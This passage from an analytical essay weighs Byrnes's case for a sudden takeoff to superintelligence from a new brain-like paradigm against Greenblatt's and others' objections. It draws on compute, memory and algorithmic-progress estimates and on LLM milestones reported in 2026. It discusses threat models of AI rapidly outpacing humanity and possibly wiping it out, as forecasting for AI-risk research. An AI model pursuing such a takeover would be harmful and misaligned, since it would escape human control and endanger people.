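Byrnes answered that an AI without the essential parts would also fail to do anything impressive that LLMs can't do, so researchers would have found those parts before his count begins. He also didn't expect researchers to gain much by adding single parts to LLMs. He thinks the cortex is what matters, and that LLM developers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. The reader then asked why so much of the hard work should come before the first impressive result and so little after it, which Byrnes's case for a simple core doesn't explain.

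Another reader defended Byrnes by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is added. This weakens the argument from evolution considerably, because even if each part of the brain was once useful to some animal, half of the parts might not make a useful AI.

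Some readers doubted that there was much left to discover. One suggested that deep learning may already be the simple core. Several newer designs match the transformer, the standard design for LLMs, but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. The brain can't use the usual form of the standard method for training artificial networks, so researchers might not recognize a familiar algorithm in the cortex. Another reader cited AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods that exploit computing power outperform methods that rely on human cleverness. Byrnes replied that brain-like AGI would be such a general method, and that Sutton himself is trying to develop new ones. In 2026 he also listed ways brains differ from LLMs: they learn continually, they plan using a model of the world, they don't imitate as LLMs do, and the cortex's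 circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. These differences suggest that the cortex runs a different algorithm, but not that this algorithm would be more efficient on a chip.

A further objection was that a human brain is useless without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults. The reader who raised it knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but of no brilliant feral children. Byrnes agreed that a programmer would have to provide a training environment, and reworded a sentence of his essay accordingly. But he thought this would be easy, using some existing virtual worlds where a young AGI could move around and stack blocks, plus free access to the internet, especially YouTube. He argued that smart, eager people with a library teach themselves to expert level and beyond. By then, though, other people have already taught them to talk and read, so the example is little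 evidence about the earliest training. The objection also counts against a sudden takeoff only if the environment is still a problem once the AI has become impressive.

The objection about memory is the easiest to check. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. At one byte each, an AI of that size would need 100 terabytes, while the RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. The reader who raised this then made assumptions in Byrnes's favor, a hundredth as many connections at two bits each, and still got 250 gigabytes. Byrnes did not reply. His earlier estimate that an adult brain stores at most 100 gigabytes suggests an answer, but the card would be enough only if a brain stores less than a third of that. Ten H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each could hold 250 gigabytes, but 100 terabytes would take 1,250 of them. Ten would be enough only if an AI needs less than a hundredth of a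 byte per synapse.

LessWrong curated the essay, with a note that it had prompted a re-evaluation of some of the strategic landscape. One reader called Byrnes "just obviously correct" and felt that LLMs had created a false sense of safety. Another was surprised that anyone found the essay new, saying that MIRI had long argued much the same. A critic complained that its controversial claims, such as a sudden breakthrough by a small group that few people are tracking, were "justified only by Steven's intuition". That criticism is fair for his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, but less so for the sudden breakthrough, which he supports with a chain of reasons. Greenblatt's 3% estimate also rests on intuition, and he said he did not consider it very stable.

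### The dispute in 2026

During their exchange, Byrnes asked Greenblatt what the steady gains in LLM efficiency consist of. Greenblatt said that much of this was proprietary and that an up-to-date review would be useful. Byrnes wrote one himself, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), because the answer bears on Greenblatt's argument about an efficiency bottleneck. A new paradigm would mature quickly if AI developers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start trying, but slowly if they need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements.

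Byrnes leans towards the view that developers get there quickly, which he vaguely associates with Christiano, even though Christiano expects a gradual takeoff. Christiano guessed in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could nearly match the AI of 2017 in three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper estimate of the work needed to take brain-like AGI from impressive to superintelligent.

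Much of his evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They examined an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than a hundredfold, which leaves a factor of more than 220 to explain.

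Byrnes attributed the rest mainly to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, and a 2022 correction to how developers set up large training runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual method would show a tenfold improvement over those years even if nobody had changed an algorithm. Byrnes estimated that, apart from these two changes, better learning algorithms had brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

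As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop. He suggested that 6× of this might come from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8× from better data. He expects brain-like AGI not to depend on training data, so the gain from better data would hardly apply to it. Byrnes acknowledged that he has never trained an LLM, and he did not consider the history of LLMs very strong evidence either way.

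Readers thought Byrnes was underestimating progress. One listed more than a dozen innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon, which the reader credited with a twofold gain. A co-author of the study replied that it deliberately stopped in mid-2023. After the feedback, Byrnes raised his estimate of progress from 3× to 5× up to 10×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher numbers. It estimates how fast the computing needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and arrives at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. That includes gains from the further training that follows text prediction, which Byrnes counts separately. It contrasts this with the standard estimate, about 3 times a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on the initial training alone. The differences matter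 a great deal if a new paradigm starts out a thousand times less efficient than the brain, as Greenblatt suggested it might:

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms since 2018 (Byrnes) | 1.3× | 26 years |
| Initial training, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3× | 6 years |
| Matching existing ability, 2023–2025, low estimate (MIRI) | 16× | 2.5 years |
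| Matching existing ability, 2023–2025, high estimate (MIRI) | 60× | 1.7 years |

Byrnes's low figure would imply a very slow takeoff if the new paradigm had such a gap to close. It supports his case only if developers start close to the ceiling, with little left to gain. The high figures fit Greenblatt's order of events, in which an ability first appears on a big cluster and later needs little compute, but they leave only about two years between those stages.

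A lack of computing power could also hold back a small team. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to LLMs helped more when developers used more computing power. If a new paradigm were similar, a team with ten chips might see little advantage over LLMs, while a company with a huge cluster would see a large one. Byrnes's scenario depends on an algorithm that works well with very little computing power.

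A LessWrong post in June 2026 made another argument against the low computing requirement. Its author argued that people's ability to learn from less data than AI systems doesn't point to a major undiscovered algorithm. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles, but the teenager already has almost two decades of other experience. The brain may also have about 15 times as many connections as one of the largest LLMs, and larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. Known techniques can save data too. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. But most such techniques save data by using more computation. The author concluded that training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times the computing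 power of the best gaming card, though a finished AGI might run on one.

Byrnes replied that he bases his estimate mainly on how much computation the brain does, and much less on how little data it needs. He agreed that it is unfair to ignore the teenager's earlier experience, but said no known algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also doubted that abundant sensory data explains human ability, since blind and deafblind people are basically as smart and competent as anyone else except at tasks that require the missing senses. The author accepted that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The author estimated that this version would need more than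 a thousand times the memory of a current Tesla's computer.

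## What language models have shown so far

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their debate a decade before the first LLMs, so later developments are a fair but only partial test of their expectations. They were arguing about the whole transition to AI far beyond humans, which LLMs have not completed.

### The 2008 expectations

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | LLMs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | A small team out of sight | Many firms that leak to one another | Several large companies |
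| How many insights? | About ten | Thousands, mostly small | A few large ones and a disputed number of small ones |
| How much hardware? | An ordinary two-gigahertz processor | A great deal | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 |
| What comes first? | Hand-written AI | Whole-brain emulation | Machine learning from human text |
| Economic effects before superintelligence? | Little or none | Gains spread across the economy | Massive investment and widespread use |

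The clearest result concerns hardware, and it favors Hanson. A two-gigahertz processor that completed one operation per cycle would need about 300 million years to train GPT-4. Yudkowsky had a much better algorithm in mind, and the success of LLMs doesn't rule one out. But developers got impressive AI by applying far more computing power to neural networks, an idea from the 1950s, which is how Hanson had said most successes in AI come about.

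The number of insights is harder to judge. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists six landmark steps towards modern LLMs, ending with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. His count is close to Yudkowsky's ten, but a list of landmarks leaves out small improvements. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of a modern LLM, but adds that developers needed many years of research to get this far. No LLM developer has left everyone else behind with a few private insights, as Yudkowsky had expected one team to do. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and five years later another company, OpenAI, used it to build ChatGPT.

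Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected the route that AI took. Hanson thought engineers would get the contents of human heads into machines by scanning brains, but LLM developers got much of that content from text. This fits his view that a mind is powerful because of what it knows. It also fits Yudkowsky's reply that an AI could simply read what people had written, although he imagined an AI that was already intelligent when it started reading.

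In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt estimated that the massive investment in AI favors the gradual view over the sudden one by about 2 to 1. The gradual view predicted such investment, he wrote, while the idea of a brain in a basement makes almost no prediction about investment in earlier AI systems, and Yudkowsky at least had expected those systems to have no economic effects. Greenblatt called this a fairly small update and did not consider the sudden view falsified. Evidence of that strength halves the odds of a sudden takeoff, which lowers a probability of 90% to about 82% and a probability of 10% to about 5%.

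Byrnes's position implies that even the 2-to-1 estimate is too high. He thinks the relationship between computing power and performance in LLMs is not evidence about a different learning algorithm. He also expects LLMs to be better, cheaper and far more widespread by the time ASI arrives, with people taking them for granted as they do cell phones. Heavy investment in LLMs therefore fits his scenario, but he wrote in 2025, after the investment had happened, so it does not count as a successful prediction. The 2-to-1 estimate counts mainly against the 2008 version of the idea.

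### Later verdicts

Christiano has been harsher about the small team. He cites Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's judgment. Elsewhere he wrote that this expectation looks "even more improbable and crazy" than it once did. Byrnes at first summarized Christiano as saying the prediction had failed. A reader objected that Christiano had described a prediction about the Higgs boson as wrong, but the view about small groups only as implausible. Byrnes agreed and changed his summary to "evidence against Eliezer's judgment and expertise". The correction matters because nobody has built ASI yet, so a prediction about who will build it can't have failed.

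In written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, Yudkowsky said in September 2021 that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for in his debate with Hanson. He used this to argue that reality can be more extreme than the part of his view he is sure of, not to concede to Hanson. He is sure that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann could improve itself into a superintelligence.

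Developers might advance AI before that point just by training larger systems for longer, and Yudkowsky treated how far this could go as a separate question. Tallinn had compared the danger to a pit with an edge, and Yudkowsky suggested calling this earlier progress "a slide", which might or might not carry an AI over the edge. On this account, the success of LLMs doesn't refute his main claim, because they may still be on the slide. But his 2011 basement scenario did not include a slide. Yudkowsky was right that he had underestimated the speed of progress, but much of that speed came from computing power, which Hanson had emphasized more than he had.

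### What Byrnes predicts about LLMs

Byrnes's premise that LLMs will never become ASI needs a separate test. His test for AGI in *Foom & Doom 1* is whether a system can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human intervention. He expects that LLMs will never manage such projects, no matter how developers train them or what software they add. He also expects them to remain research tools, like the programming library PyTorch, the preprint server arXiv and Google, rather than become autonomous researchers comparable to people.

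Byrnes used the example of running a restaurant to explain to a reader what he thinks LLMs lack. He said that people who expect LLMs to become AGI tend to imagine a project that collects emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or builds a simulated restaurant for the AI to practice in, though no human owner has ever needed either. The reader replied that the difference hardly matters for the speed of takeoff if AIs can do the extra work quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed that it would hardly matter in that case, but doubted that AIs could always do the work, since the necessary data may not exist.

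The company test cannot confirm that LLMs will never found a company, however long we wait. LLMs could also transform science without founding one. Byrnes acknowledged in 2026 that he found it "tricky" to turn the limitation he believes LLMs have into concrete predictions. He was confident that they could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, and he leaned towards thinking they could not wipe out humanity. LLMs could do a great deal without contradicting either view.

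Greenblatt's forecast is easier to compare with events. If AGI arrives before 2035, he gives about a 65% chance that LLMs basically scaled to it, meaning they became able to fully automate AI research. He found it hard to imagine moving above 90% or below 30%. He includes LLMs trained further by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Another reader wanted an earlier deadline, 2030 to 2032, because by then growth in computing power should slow and developers should run short of new text. If LLMs had not automated AI research by then, that reader would see strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm.

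Greenblatt put the chance that developers would reach ASI basically by scaling LLMs at perhaps 30%, so he and Byrnes both think ASI will probably need more than that. They disagree about what LLMs will do before then. Byrnes had compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies LLMs would automate a large share of human work before a new paradigm overtook them. The world would then look very different from the one in which Byrnes expects ASI to appear.

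### Byrnes's views in 2026

In June 2026 Byrnes said he regretted having written in an older post that LLMs might "plateau". He noted that chess programs have not plateaued, since each new version of Stockfish crushes the one before, yet they will not take over the world. In the view he was describing, LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that are essential. This view is clearer than the claim that LLMs might plateau, but it is harder to test, because any task on which LLMs improve can be counted among the things they were going to be good at.

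A month later Byrnes argued that LLMs still get most of their abilities from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Companies spend a lot of computing power on reinforcement learning, but it conveys far less information per hour of computing. He estimated that if reinforcement learning took half of the computing power used in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He illustrated this with an invented task that an LLM completes 0.1% of the time after learning from text and 90% of the time after reinforcement learning. That 900-fold gain amounts to about 10 bits (log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8), while he attributed 322 bits to imitation for getting the model from random output to 0.1%.

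Byrnes cited Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that, given up to about a thousand attempts, models without reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported tasks on which only the models with reinforcement learning succeeded. Byrnes warned against relying much on these results, which came from older, open models.

As one reader pointed out, the calculation is a poor measure of importance. A model may need many bits to store facts such as which pastry made a bakery famous, and few to store a better way of reasoning. Byrnes accepted that reinforcement learning makes a huge practical difference, but he wanted to explain where LLMs do well. He thought they did best when they had both human examples to copy and answers a computer could check. He considered it an open question whether checkable answers alone could take them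 far beyond anything people had thought of.

He applied the same idea to mathematics. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He said LLMs absorb the knowledge mathematicians have built up and then adjust it a little. If LLMs were doing what AlphaZero did, mathematicians would need years of study to follow the results, just as a teenager needs years to get from an introductory number theory class to the research frontier. Instead, experts could quickly understand the new proofs using concepts they already had.

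### The record to December 2026

AI was already progressing faster than many people had forecast. In January 2026 the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. By early March the forecast looked too conservative. The blogger had also predicted that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and later decided that this was wrong too, but found the case ambiguous on a closer look. A LessWrong user who had been skeptical of LLMs lost a bet about their progress after a strong result from Claude Opus 4.6, and now thinks it more likely than not that AGI will come very soon.

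The gains were uneven, though. The August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* compiled public data on the rate of discoveries in several fields. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while optimizations showed no dramatic change. The note covered only published discoveries, so it could have missed progress inside the AI companies. Its finding on mathematics predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

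AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI decides what to try, which seems to be the part of research least like using a tool. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. PyTorch runs whatever experiment a researcher chooses, so it is no longer a good comparison for language models. But the model was given the eight problems, and a person who invents a new paradigm also has to find the problem.

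The Riemann hypothesis, an example Byrnes himself chose, is a harder test. It says that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Anthropic reported on 10 August 2026, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but Anthropic said an unreleased version raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved".

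Just over three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

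The proof refutes Byrnes's claim that LLMs belong in a category with PyTorch and Google, at least in mathematics. It leaves open his narrower claim, which he repeated in 2026, that LLMs will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new AI paradigm. In mathematics, an LLM has a vast literature to learn from and a computer can check its work, the combination Byrnes had said suits LLMs best. Alpöge also guided the approach until near the end, so the proof does not show that an AI can carry out an ambitious project alone. The proof is also not evidence about the company test, since running a business involves years of decisions that no computer can check.

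Byrnes had used the problem as an example of one whose solution might be hard to find but look simple afterwards. The proof was hard to find, since the hypothesis stood open for 167 years, but it is less clear whether the proof looks simple. A version posted on 25 November has 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed this version that month in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip, so the number of lines is a poor guide to how many ideas a proof contains. The time experts need to absorb the proof would be a better test of Byrnes's view. If they need years to learn new concepts from it, then LLMs are doing what he said in July they were not doing.

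### If LLMs find the next paradigm

Byrnes says his argument would hold even if LLMs discovered the new paradigm by themselves. In 2026 he again said that who invents the new paradigm makes little difference to the technical problem of making the resulting AI safe, though it could affect when that AI arrives.

The autumn's results make the fallback more important. Byrnes compared finding the core of intelligence to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and an LLM has now helped to prove it. If the comparison holds, LLMs may be able to help find the core too. Even before the autumn, one LessWrong writer who also expects LLMs to fall short of transformative AI gave a 50% chance that LLMs will find the better architecture by 2030. Another commenter was more doubtful, arguing that LLMs may write a hundred times faster than a person can think, but they acquire deep new skills only when developers train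 another model, which takes weeks or months. The commenter thought LLMs could automate the training of their successors and still do little to speed up the invention of ASI.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the wait for a new paradigm could be short even without much help from LLMs. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if *A* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next is *A* ÷ (*A* + *t*). That chance falls to 75% when *t* is a third of *A*. By his count, LLMs were nine years old in 2026 and modern deep learning was sixteen, so he gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as LLMs within three years and of one as large as deep learning within about five. The method is very rough, but it counters the view that the need for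 a new paradigm is a reason not to worry. A commenter under Byrnes's essay was more cautious and gave about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if progress in LLMs fizzles out.

Alexander also expects the big companies to be first to exploit a new paradigm, because they already have the computing power and would try the alternatives they had on hand if LLMs stopped improving. If an LLM discovered the new algorithm instead, it would most likely do so inside one of a few large companies, which own the strongest LLMs and often use them internally before anyone else can. People there would be watching for such a discovery. Byrnes could still be right about how quickly ASI would follow, but the team that built it would not be obscure and would have a huge cluster of chips from the start. If the algorithm needed as little computing power as he believes, the team's head start would last only until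 the method leaked.
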